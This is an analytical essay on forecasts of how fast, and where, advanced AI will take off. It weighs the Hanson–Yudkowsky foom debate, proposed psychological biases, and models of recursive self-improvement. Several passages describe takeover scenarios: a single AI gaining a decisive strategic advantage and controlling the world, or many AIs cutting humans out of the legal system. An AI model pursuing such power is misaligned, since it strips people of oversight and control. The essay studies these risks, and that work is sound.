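# Psychological Biases in Forecasts of How Fast, and Where, Advanced AI Will Take Off

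## What takeoff speed and locus mean, and why bias is suspected

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about its speed (how long the period will last) and its locus (where it will happen). Some expect a single project to pass through it in days and come out stronger than everyone else combined. Others expect many companies and countries to go through it together, over years or decades. No past event closely resembles takeoff, so both camps rely partly on judgment, and some forecasters have long suspected that human psychology biases that judgment. An instinct for spotting individuals who gather power and a cultural habit of crediting lone inventors could push forecasts toward a fast takeoff by a single project, while a poor feel for compound growth could push them the other way.

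### How to measure the speed of a takeoff

*Speed* here means how long takeoff lasts. The most common terms for it come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine roughly matches a human adult in general reasoning to the point when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Speed matters because in a takeoff of a few days people could rely only on preparations they had already made, while over decades they would have time to pass laws, negotiate treaties and try again after early failures.

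Takeoff speed is a separate question from when takeoff begins. Someone can think human-level AI is fifty years away and still expect the step beyond it to take a week.

More recent forecasters have looked for start and end points that are easier to observe. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the "Automated Coder", which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to a model that surpasses human scientists in every domain. For a laboratory at full speed, which puts half of its computing power into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety, the paper uses the AI Futures Project's figure of 18 months.

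Eighteen months would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms, but the two definitions may measure different periods. A machine that automates programming may still fall short of a human adult at other things, so the period may begin earlier under the newer definition. It may also end earlier, because beating every human scientist is easier than outthinking humanity as a whole. Two forecasters can therefore give different durations while expecting much the same events.

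Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested judging takeoff speed by the economy instead of the machine. As worded in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. If output never doubles within a single year, no takeoff in this sense has happened. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year, roughly the recent pace, takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. In a slow takeoff, then, the world gets a few years of growth at around 19 percent as a warning before growth reaches 100 percent. Even that would be far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

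AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, checked how often economic growth has failed the same test over other timescales. Its researchers took estimates of world output going back to prehistory and looked for any doubling in *n* years that did not follow a doubling in 4*n* years. They found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard, because growth had sped up in stages beforehand. The records for both exceptions are very sparse, and the researchers call the older one less clear.

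Economic output is an imperfect measure of takeoff speed because it depends on how quickly people put AI to use as well as on how capable the AI is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate disagreement about how fast capabilities will grow from disagreement about how fast they will spread through the economy and society. A forecaster can expect AI to advance rapidly in the laboratory while hospitals and factories take decades to reorganise around it. That would be a slow takeoff or none at all by Christiano's test, but it could be a fast one by Bostrom's time-based measure. Christiano's test would also not detect a machine that seized control before it had changed production much.

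### Locus, and why it is a separate question

*Locus* means where takeoff happens, whether in one project, in a few, or across the whole economy. In a *local takeoff*, one initially small project outgrows the rest of the world. "Foom" is the nickname for a fast takeoff, and most people who use the word have a local takeoff in mind.

Local takeoff could produce what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. As early as 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished having such a lead from using it, arguing that a mind more powerful than any other might still leave people alone if its goals gave weight to their happiness. Locus concerns only whether there would be a single winner, and whether that winner would be benign depends on its goals.

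Speed and locus can combine in four ways, each illustrated by a scenario below. Bostrom's moderate takeoffs belong in the upper row if they last months and in the lower row if they last years.

| | Local: in one project | Worldwide: across the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast: months or less** | One laboratory's AI redesigns its own software over a week. By the time rivals notice, it has a decisive strategic advantage. | Dozens of firms in several countries run similar systems and copy one another's improvements within days. World output doubles in a few months, and no firm ever leads by much. |
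| **Slow: years or more** | One company starts with a small lead, guards its methods and puts its profits back into research. After twenty years it produces more than the rest of the world combined. | AI spreads through farms, offices and factories over decades, as electricity did. Thousands of firms contribute, and nobody can name the year in which it began. |

The speed and locus of takeoff are loosely related. A fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely, because if takeoff lasts a week, a rival a month behind has not yet started when the leader finishes. But a fast takeoff can still be worldwide if improvements leak quickly enough, and a slow one can still end with a single winner if the leader can use its advantage to extend its lead.

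Quantitative models often address either speed or locus, but not both. The basic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* follows a single "frontier" of AI development and adds rivals only later, so its 18-month figure is an estimate of speed and does not indicate whether one laboratory or ten would be at the frontier when that period ends.

### How the dispute arose

The argument took its modern form in November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked readers to imagine a company named UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance, and then why anyone should find the same plan more believable when a small team of AI minds carried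 it out. Yudkowsky, who thought a self-improving AI could do something similar, responded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), along with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on what affects how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others, but disagreed about how those conditions would apply to AI. Early on, Hanson listed several. For example, a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens the gap, while leaks of information between rivals narrow it. After some dispute over wording, Yudkowsky accepted every item, proposed several more, and complained that Hanson should have titled the post "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Both thought change could be fast. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the whole economy double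 within months, which belongs in the upper right of the table, but he doubted that one project would do it alone.

Suspicions of bias arose at the same time. Hanson's posts in the exchange included "Abstract/Distant Future Bias" and "The Bad Guy Bias".

Bostrom's 2014 book brought the subject to readers beyond the blogs. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* describes his argument for this as among the most controversial in the book and finds it unconvincing. In his review of the book, Hanson again objected to the idea that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the world.

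Four years later, Christiano (2018) restated the disagreement in *Takeoff speeds* and argued for slow takeoff, reasoning that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI before anybody builds the powerful one. The essay opens by calling a breakthrough within a small group "fast" and a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm "slow". This wording treats locus as part of speed, as many later discussions have done, and makes it hard to express Hanson's combination of rapid growth and no single winner.

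Magnus Vinding, a writer on ethics and the future, stated the suspicion of psychological bias most directly in *Two biases relevant to expected AI scenarios* (2021). He proposed that two tendencies inflate the probability people give to a fast local takeoff. One is a wariness of would-be dominators that humans may have evolved in small egalitarian groups, an idea he took from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. The other is a Western habit of explaining history and invention through outstanding individuals, which he drew from Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution. Vinding conceded that even if both tendencies are real, it would be a mistake to dismiss a fast local takeoff because of them, and he treated them only as reasons to be somewhat more sceptical and to take a second look.

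### What makes a belief biased

That caution is warranted, because a belief can have a psychological cause without being wrong. Someone who fears snakes because ancestors who feared them lived longer may still be right about the snake on the path. A bias is a tendency to err consistently in the same direction, like a kitchen scale that adds 50 grams to everything. Explaining why people find it natural to imagine one AI project taking over is therefore only the first step in an objection. The critic also has to show that the tendency operates when people think about AI projects, rather than ambitious neighbours, and that it carries their forecasts further than the evidence warrants.

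Errors in forecasts are difficult to identify when nobody knows the right answer, but some show up anyway. Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of the same milestone can shift experts' estimates of when it will arrive by ten to fifteen years. If two wordings ask for the same date but get different answers, at least one set of answers must be wrong, whatever the true date is. Experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is weaker evidence of error, because the later milestone also requires the economy to deploy the machines. Both findings concern when AI will arrive, and neither shows that forecasters lean towards expecting a single winner.

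Forecasts of takeoff leave more room for intuition than most forecasts do. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and over hundreds of forecasts can discover and correct a habit of predicting too much rain. Forecasters of advanced AI can't do this because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to calibrate itself. Extending a trend line offers limited help because it assumes that progress will stay continuous, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute. Forecasters can also draw on historical comparisons, but they have to decide which ones count, and the spread of farming, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb suggest very different expectations.

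Mathematical models make assumptions explicit but still require judgment. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, its forecast for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later. A significant part of that shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before full automation. Forecasters who share an employer can differ by more than that. Two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, found that their timelines for key milestones differed by factors of two or three, and they attributed the gap to intuitions and assumptions as well as evidence. Careful people can read thin evidence differently, so none of this proves bias, but it does mean that the usual checks are unlikely to catch a bias if one exists.

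Vinding and Hanson suspect that instinct and culture make a sudden takeover by one project seem more likely than it is. Yudkowsky and Bostrom gave reasons for thinking that one project could pull ahead quickly, and those reasons should be judged on their merits, regardless of why people find them appealing. A third view is that human error runs mostly the other way, because people underestimate exponential growth and so are unprepared for fast change.

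However, the suspicion about instincts mainly concerns locus, while the worry about underestimated growth concerns speed, so both could be right. Forecasters might overestimate the chance of a single winner and underestimate the pace of change. They would then be most likely to neglect the scenario in the upper right of the table, where the whole world changes quickly and nobody is in charge.

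## The argument that instincts make a sudden takeover by one project seem too likely

Vinding does not try to show in his essay that a fast local takeoff is impossible. He asks why the scenario comes so readily to mind, and whether the answer should make people less confident in it. His argument has seven steps:

1. For most of their history humans lived in small egalitarian groups whose members joined forces to stop anyone from dominating them. Boehm's term for such a group is a *reverse dominance hierarchy*.
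2. Evolution may therefore have left people acutely alert to *upstarts*, individuals who try to rise above the group and take over. People may even have mental machinery specialised for spotting them.
3. Separately, people in Western societies tend to explain events through individuals and their traits. Henrich calls this an *individualism bias*, and it leads people to credit great inventions to heroic inventors.
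4. In reality, innovation comes mostly from many small contributions by many people in contact with one another.
5. A fast local takeoff matches what both tendencies lead people to look for, because one agent invents its way to power over everyone else.
6. People find a scenario more believable when it matches a pattern they are already looking for.
7. Some of the confidence people have in a fast local takeoff may therefore come from these tendencies instead of from evidence, so they should re-examine it with somewhat more scepticism.

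The argument depends on step 6, which Vinding leaves unstated and which is the least secure of the seven. People can watch for something without expecting it. A store detective, for example, watches every customer for signs of theft but may still know that only about one in a hundred steals. The instinct could even push forecasts the other way. In the groups Boehm describes, upstarts tend to lose because the others unite against them, so people with instincts shaped by that experience might expect the world to unite against a dangerous AI project and win. To support step 6, a critic would have to show that more watchful people give higher odds to a single winner, and Vinding offers no evidence of this.

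Step 4 is about innovation, not the people who forecast it. If innovation really is spread across many contributors, that is a direct reason to doubt a local takeoff, whether or not forecasters are biased. Vinding uses this point to show that the intuition conflicts with what historians of technology know.

An instinct to watch for upstarts could make people too ready to picture a single agent gathering power, but it has no obvious bearing on how fast they expect that to happen, since a would-be chief who spends years collecting allies is as much an upstart as one who seizes power overnight.

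Individualism bias also mainly affects forecasts of where takeoff will happen, because it puts one inventor or laboratory at the centre of events, but it has some effect on forecasts of speed too. People who believe that great inventions come from single minds should expect progress in larger, more sudden steps than people who believe that each inventor adds a little to a long process. Neither bias would lead people to overrate a fast takeoff across the whole economy, because that scenario has no central figure.

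Vinding also worries that people neglect institutions while they watch for a single powerful agent. Our ancestors had almost no large-scale systems to think about, so it would be unsurprising if people found individuals far more interesting than institutions. He argues that even if AI systems come to dominate the future, the best way to influence it might be to improve institutions rather than work on individual AI systems.

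Hanson had raised a related worry in "The Bad Guy Bias", a 2008 post in his debate with Yudkowsky. Psychologists had found that people see a tragedy as worse when someone caused it deliberately, and Hanson inferred that people would worry too much about evil alien intent and too little about accidents. Yudkowsky agreed that people had this bias, writing that they kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when he wanted to explain how well-meant projects go wrong. But his scenario has a single winner and no villain, so this bias gives little reason to doubt it.

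### An older suspicion about self-sufficient tribes

More than twenty years before Vinding's essay, Hanson (1999) traced the idea of a local takeoff to a different small-group instinct. *Dreams of Autarky* argued that futurists expect too much *autarky*, or self-sufficiency, in the technologies and societies they imagine. Its examples included space colonies that import almost nothing from Earth, small factories that can make anything (including copies of themselves), and a "local singularity", an early name for a local takeoff, in which one part of the world manages with unusually little help from the rest.

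Hanson's explanation was that human minds evolved when a tribe of a few dozen people could supply most of its own needs. The worldwide division of labour is only a few centuries old, and people still underrate how much they depend on it. He cited their willingness to restrict trade between nations as evidence. He suggested that futurists may unconsciously picture the community of the future as a largely self-sufficient tribe.

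A local takeoff would require a field of technology powerful enough for a small group to take over the world with it, and self-contained enough for that group to keep advancing it alone. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology. Computer chips, for example, get harder to shrink with each generation, and manufacturers can keep shrinking them only because a richer world can spend more on the problem.

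Vinding suspects that people are too alert to powerful individuals, whereas Hanson suspects that they overlook how much every group relies on outsiders. A forecaster could make either mistake without the other. For example, someone who doesn't particularly fear upstarts might still forget that an AI laboratory depends on other companies for its chips and electricity.

When Hanson reposted parts of the essay during the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky suggested that Hanson might be the prejudiced one, expecting factories to keep trading parts only because they always had. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer does most of its work on its own general-purpose processor, even though sending information to a distant specialised machine costs almost nothing. Hanson answered that both arrangements were old enough to be traditional and that each probably suited its circumstances. Yudkowsky's example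 is weaker now, because much of today's AI runs on specialised chips in distant data centres, but the exchange shows how easily each side can attribute the other's view to habit.

Hanson anticipated this problem in 1999. He wrote that people who expect dramatic change can accuse their critics of wishful thinking, and the critics can make the same accusation in return. As a remedy, he proposed that people look hardest for biases on their own side. Hanson himself expected very large changes, and he presented the dream of autarky as a fault of his own camp.

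### How could one small project out-innovate the world?

Hanson's main objection to a local takeoff does not depend on psychology. He set it out in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He accepted that machines would probably become better than people at nearly every mental task, but not that a single machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, would go within weeks from losing to one person with ordinary tools to overpowering everyone. He argued that the rest of the world is already innovating as well as it can, and asked what would let one small project do it so much faster.

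He considered several possible answers and found each one wanting:

- **Feedback.** Better software helps programmers write still better software. But if it helps programmers everywhere about equally, the whole world speeds up and the project gains no lead.
- **Secrecy.** A project that hides its discoveries stops rivals from building on them. It also gives up the money it could have earned by selling them, which it needs in order to grow.
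- **A better theory of intelligence.** Hanson doubted that there was much of one to find. To him, "intelligence" is a name for being good at many mental tasks by combining many good *modules*, or specialised components. A machine that innovated better across the board would need better versions of thousands of them, and he thought that was too much work for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons and rockets.

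Hanson also drew on his nine years as an AI researcher, which had ended two decades earlier. In that time, he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference to how well a system worked.

Hanson summed up the objection with an analogy. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry, carrying it into the town square and ordering everyone to bow down before it. This now looks silly, because industry is spread over thousands of places and needed thousands of inventions. Hanson thought that expecting one project to invent a superintelligence was the same kind of mistake.

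The blacksmith comparison illustrates the objection but does not prove it, since it holds only if intelligence has as many separate parts as industry does. One reader replied under the post with the example of the shipping container. Malcolm McLean did not invent ships, trucks or ports, but his idea of making the box the unit of transport reshaped world trade. Shipping companies and ports around the world adopted containers, though, and McLean never came to control world trade, so the example is better evidence that a single insight can have enormous effects than that it will produce a single winner.

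In "Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now", a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson spelled out what a believer in foom has to accept. A small team finds a big improvement in the design of its AI. The improved AI helps the team find several more, while everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less. The AI then becomes better than the rest of the world put together at one crucial task, perhaps stealing resources or innovation itself. It uses that advantage to gather resources until it is more powerful than everyone else combined. The whole process takes between a few hours and a few months. Hanson also allowed for a version in which the AI crosses a natural threshold beyond which a larger system becomes far more capable than its size would suggest.

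He stressed that this forecast goes far beyond smart machines and rapid growth. It also requires one team to outpace the rest of the world, even though the rest of the world has smart machines too.

Hanson cared about this claim because he thought it determined how much effort society should put into reducing AI risk. Companies and governments are already more powerful than any individual, but law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. None of these would restrain a project that had outgrown the rest of the world, so safety would depend on how its builders designed the AI at the start. He argued that if such a takeover is unlikely, most work on AI risk can wait.

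That conclusion does not follow as easily as he suggests. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described a danger with no single winner, in which many AIs trade with one another, agree on terms and cut humans out of the legal system. Someone who corrected a bias about locus would have reason to worry less about one project but might still worry about all the projects together.

### Villains and geniuses

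Hanson combines his direct objection with his psychological suspicion in *The Age of Em* (2016). *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. In it, Hanson compares the local takeoff to a "super-villain comic book plot" in which a lone genius has a flash of insight and builds a genius AI, which works in a hidden laboratory until it can invent super-weapons and take over the world. He adds that believers often appeal to familiar myths about geniuses who revolutionised science and weaponry, which is similar to Vinding's point about heroic inventors.

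The passage then lists fifteen arguments against the scenario, several with citations. They include claims that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates. A reader complained that the sources Hanson cited gave much weaker support than his confident assertions suggested. Muehlhauser, who had called Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, agreed.

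Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that this kind of diagnosis didn't fit him. Hanson seemed to think that the scenario's drama was a main source of bias, but Yudkowsky said he wasn't telling himself a story about a final battle between good and evil. In his version, the danger comes from the builders' own mistakes, and the enemy they have to defeat is themselves. He could still have been biased, since a person can enjoy a subtler drama too, but his reply shows how hard it is to tell from outside which story, if any, makes a forecast attractive to the person who holds it.

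Hanson offered a more specific diagnosis in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said many people have an emotional attitude towards intelligence. They think of John von Neumann, the mathematician famous for his speed and range, and conclude that he must have had perhaps five core abilities that were better than other people's, rather than a hundred thousand small ones. Anyone who thinks of intelligence this way will expect AI researchers to find a few large breakthroughs. Because one team could find most of them and each would produce a large jump, a sudden takeoff led by one project will seem more likely.

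In the same interview, Hanson said he gave foom a probability above zero but thought many people still overestimated it. He said he would change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence of important design differences between human and primate brains.

In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, partly because he expected it to require so many separate tools. Progress since then has made that estimate look far too long, which is some evidence against his view that intelligence is a huge collection of small parts. It is weaker evidence against his doubt that a single project will win, because many companies together could have built the parts quickly.

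### Does distance make forecasts too confident?

Hanson's 2008 post "Abstract/Distant Future Bias" relied on *construal level theory*, developed by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, less likely to happen, or more socially distant. A student might think of studying next year as "doing well in school" and of studying tonight as "reading a textbook". Hanson quoted a finding that students were more confident an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to take place further in the future.

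He concluded from results like these that people are too confident about distant futures, rely too much on theories and broad trends, and neglect detail. He thought they also tend to imagine a global conflict with a united and alien "them". A local takeoff fits that description well. The usual version has one machine, one team and one outcome, with no suppliers, lawsuits or employees who leave for a competitor.

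But Hanson's own forecasts also depended on theory and broad trends, including the long-run growth of the world economy. If distance makes people too confident in theory and trends, that is a reason to be less confident in both his forecasts and Yudkowsky's, not a reason to expect many winners rather than one.

Hanson had ended by describing a future that he thought people neglect, in which trillions of quirky creatures mostly get along in varied local cultures. Yudkowsky objected that even if people are biased towards a picture with nine features, it does not follow that the truth is the opposite on all nine. If, for illustration, each feature has an independent 50 percent chance of being right, the full picture and its exact opposite each have 1 chance in 512. Similarly, doubting that one project will win within a week does not imply that thousands of firms will share the gains, because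 one project might win over ten years, or five might win together. Hanson replied that people seem to keep adding matching details to a scenario however many it already has.

Later evidence has weakened the case for construal level theory. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested its central claim with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. In the experiment on time, participants imagined activities in either the near or the more distant future and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. Out of 19 choices, the near group picked the abstract description 9.09 times on average and the distant group 9.41 times, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 study. Distance in space and low likelihood had effects close to zero. Social distance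 seemed to make people think less abstractly, the opposite of the prediction, but that effect vanished once the researchers accounted for many of the abstract descriptions sounding more positive.

Defenders of the theory responded in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, blaming inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions. They also reported a new study that found an effect of distance in time. Inattention alone probably does not explain the difference. When Calderon and colleagues removed everyone who failed a comprehension check, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, although it was no longer clearly above zero.

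In a separate project, researchers repeated 20 randomly selected studies with samples two and a half times the original size, and 19 failed to replicate, according to SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract.

Calderon and colleagues measured how abstractly people think, not how confident their predictions are, so Hanson could still be right that distant subjects make people overconfident. But he inferred much of the bias from a theory that now has much weaker support, so his claim deserves little weight in an argument about takeoff.

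### Whether a belief's origin bears on its truth

The most obvious objection to Vinding and Hanson is that a belief with a psychological cause can still be true. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake that philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*. Hanson granted the point in 2008, though he thought a bias should make people hesitate. How much they should hesitate depends on whether they were treating their intuition as evidence.

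Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 7, or 12.5 percent, for a fast local takeoff. The scenario also feels intuitively right, and the forecaster treats this feeling as evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people would have the feeling if the scenario were true than if it were false. If they would have it three times as often, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 3 and gets 3 to 7, or 30 percent.

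Now suppose Vinding is right and people would have the feeling almost as often if the scenario were false, because they are inclined to see upstarts and heroic inventors everywhere. If the feeling is only 1.125 times as common when the scenario is true, the odds become 1.125 to 7, or about 14 percent. The same calculation is easier to follow with 800 imaginary worlds, of which 100 are heading for a fast local takeoff and 700 are not:

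| | Feeling is a useful sign (strength 3) | Feeling arises almost regardless (strength 1.125) |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds heading for a local takeoff where people have the feeling | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other worlds where people have the feeling | 210 of 700 | 560 of 700 |
| Chance of a local takeoff, given the feeling | 90 of 300, or 30% | 90 of 650, or about 14% |

Learning about the bias cuts the forecast by more than half, but not below the 12.5 percent where the forecaster began, because discovering that a feeling is poor evidence for a takeoff is not evidence against one. To go lower, the forecaster would need direct evidence, such as Hanson's argument that one project cannot out-innovate the world.

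Another forecaster might also have reached 30 percent, but only by weighing arguments about computing power, software and secrecy. This forecaster never counted the intuition as evidence, so the estimate should stay at 30 percent.

The correction also matters when people treat agreement as evidence. If three forecasters had independent intuitions that each tripled the odds of a local takeoff, together they would raise the odds from 1:7 to 27:7, a probability of 79 percent. If all three intuitions came from the same instinct, the second and third would add almost nothing. Anyone convinced of a local takeoff because so many thoughtful people find it plausible would then have to revise their forecast substantially.

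Few forecasters rely on arguments alone, since most arguments about takeoff include a premise that someone has to judge by intuition. Yudkowsky held in 2008 that intelligence is mostly a matter of architecture, and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights. If admiration for geniuses made that premise look stronger to him than it was, the correction should apply first to the premise and then to the conclusion he drew from it. A critic would have to show that admiration, rather than the evidence he cited, made the premise look strong. Yudkowsky doubted that two people could settle such a question by debate. He wrote that once they start arguing about how far each can trust their own judgment, the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

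## The argument that one project really could pull ahead quickly

Yudkowsky preferred to argue about mechanisms. The case for a fast local takeoff rests on four claims about them: AI can do the work of improving AI, each improvement brings the next one sooner, the project where this begins keeps most of the gains, and its lead then grows large enough to give it control of the world. Someone could come to believe all four without any feelings about villains or geniuses, so each deserves to be tested against evidence.

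### Good's feedback loop

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set out the basic idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

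He got the date wrong, but the loop does not depend on it. However, if each design were far harder to find than the last, even a smarter machine would take longer to find it, and progress would fade. The loop also need not produce a single winner, because a thousand laboratories could each own an ultraintelligent machine. Later writers have tried to address both problems.

### Returns on reinvestment

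In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned Good's idea into a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI uses its present ability to improve AI, how much additional ability does it gain for the next round of improvement?

He illustrated the question with the first self-sustaining man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the Chicago pile *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth rate therefore depended on both *k* and the time between one generation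 of neutrons and the next.

Yudkowsky used *k* to separate three outcomes for AI, without claiming that intelligence behaves like uranium. If returns are below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If they are slightly above 1, AI progress resembles ordinary economic growth, in which many people and firms reinvest and no single one contributes much. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If returns are well above 1 and each round of improvement is short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

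Short rounds of improvement matter because gains compound. An investment that earns 0.1 percent an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the investor reinvests the gains. That is far more than an investment that multiplies money a hundredfold in a year, though the hundredfold return sounds better. For the same reason, Yudkowsky expected an AI to rewrite its software or obtain more computing time before it turned to slower improvements, such as a new chip factory.

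Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight, yet each further improvement in the brains of human ancestors did not seem to take ten times as long as the last. People have since used brains of much the same design to invent farming, science and computers. An AI could improve the mind that does the inventing, so he thought the record of human economic growth would understate what it could do.

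The fossil record is weak evidence for a growth rate because it covers a single lineage and contains no measurements of intelligence. Yudkowsky also conceded that the returns were hard to quantify and that different steps are probably hard for engineers than for evolution. The record better supports the more modest claim that nothing obvious makes minds suddenly harder to improve once they reach the human level.

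### Why a value above one makes progress accelerate

More recent work uses data on AI research rather than evolution as evidence. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked whether AI systems could set off an intelligence explosion by improving software alone, without more chips. They report in their abstract, in Forethought's *Our research*, that the measured returns to research on algorithms could be high enough to overcome diminishing returns.

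The central quantity in this model is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Efficiency here means how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research each month. But good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the last.

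If *r* is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, and a workforce twice as productive finishes it in the same time. If *r* is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice as much research, so it takes less time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table starts with a six-month doubling and assumes that AI researchers never duplicate one another's work.

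| *r* | Research for the next doubling, relative to the last | Time for the next doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | About 510 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | About 20 months |

In practice researchers do duplicate work. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), includes this in an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas. If *A* is the efficiency of the software and *C* the computing power devoted to research, then *A* grows at a rate proportional to

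*C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and lower if they get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With *C* fixed, growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. In these terms *r* is λ divided by β, so the threshold is again *r* = 1.

Ord points out that this model covers only an explosion in the amount of AI labour. A laboratory could end up with a thousand times as many digital researchers, each no cleverer than before. Ord regards that as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

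### What could stop the acceleration

Computing power may be the most serious bottleneck. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and some improvements help only in larger training runs. Davidson accepts this in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), where he suggests that algorithms might improve half as fast if computing power for training stopped growing. That would halve *r*, which he says could very plausibly block a software explosion. If *r* fell from 1.5 to 0.75, for example, each doubling would take 26 percent longer than the last instead of 21 percent less time. Because one uncertain factor of two can reverse the forecast, neither outcome deserves much confidence.

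Time is another constraint, because training a new model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this, but Ord doubts that the time needed for each round of AI improving AI can shrink towards zero. Unless it does, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while the rounds get shorter, then settle at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally level off as it nears some limit.

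Ord notes that even if automation made research only ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year. He also expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

Data could slow things down too. AI systems learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and examples, and no such library will exist for methods that AI invents. Laboratories can now improve their training data by paying human experts, but that will not help once AI is better than the experts. Davidson argues that these problems would slow every doubling by about the same proportion, so each would still take less time than the one before. If three doublings would have taken 6, 4.2 and 3 months, a 50 percent delay makes them 9, 6.3 and 4.5. The argument fails if the percentage delay grows from one doubling to the next,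 as it might if each new method were stranger than the last.

A deeper objection is that AI could learn only so much inside a laboratory. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work, which in many cases nobody has ever recorded. Davidson expects automated researchers to invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does, after which a few months of data collection would be enough. He points out that one learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both chess and Go. But those games have fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike hospital work or negotiation.

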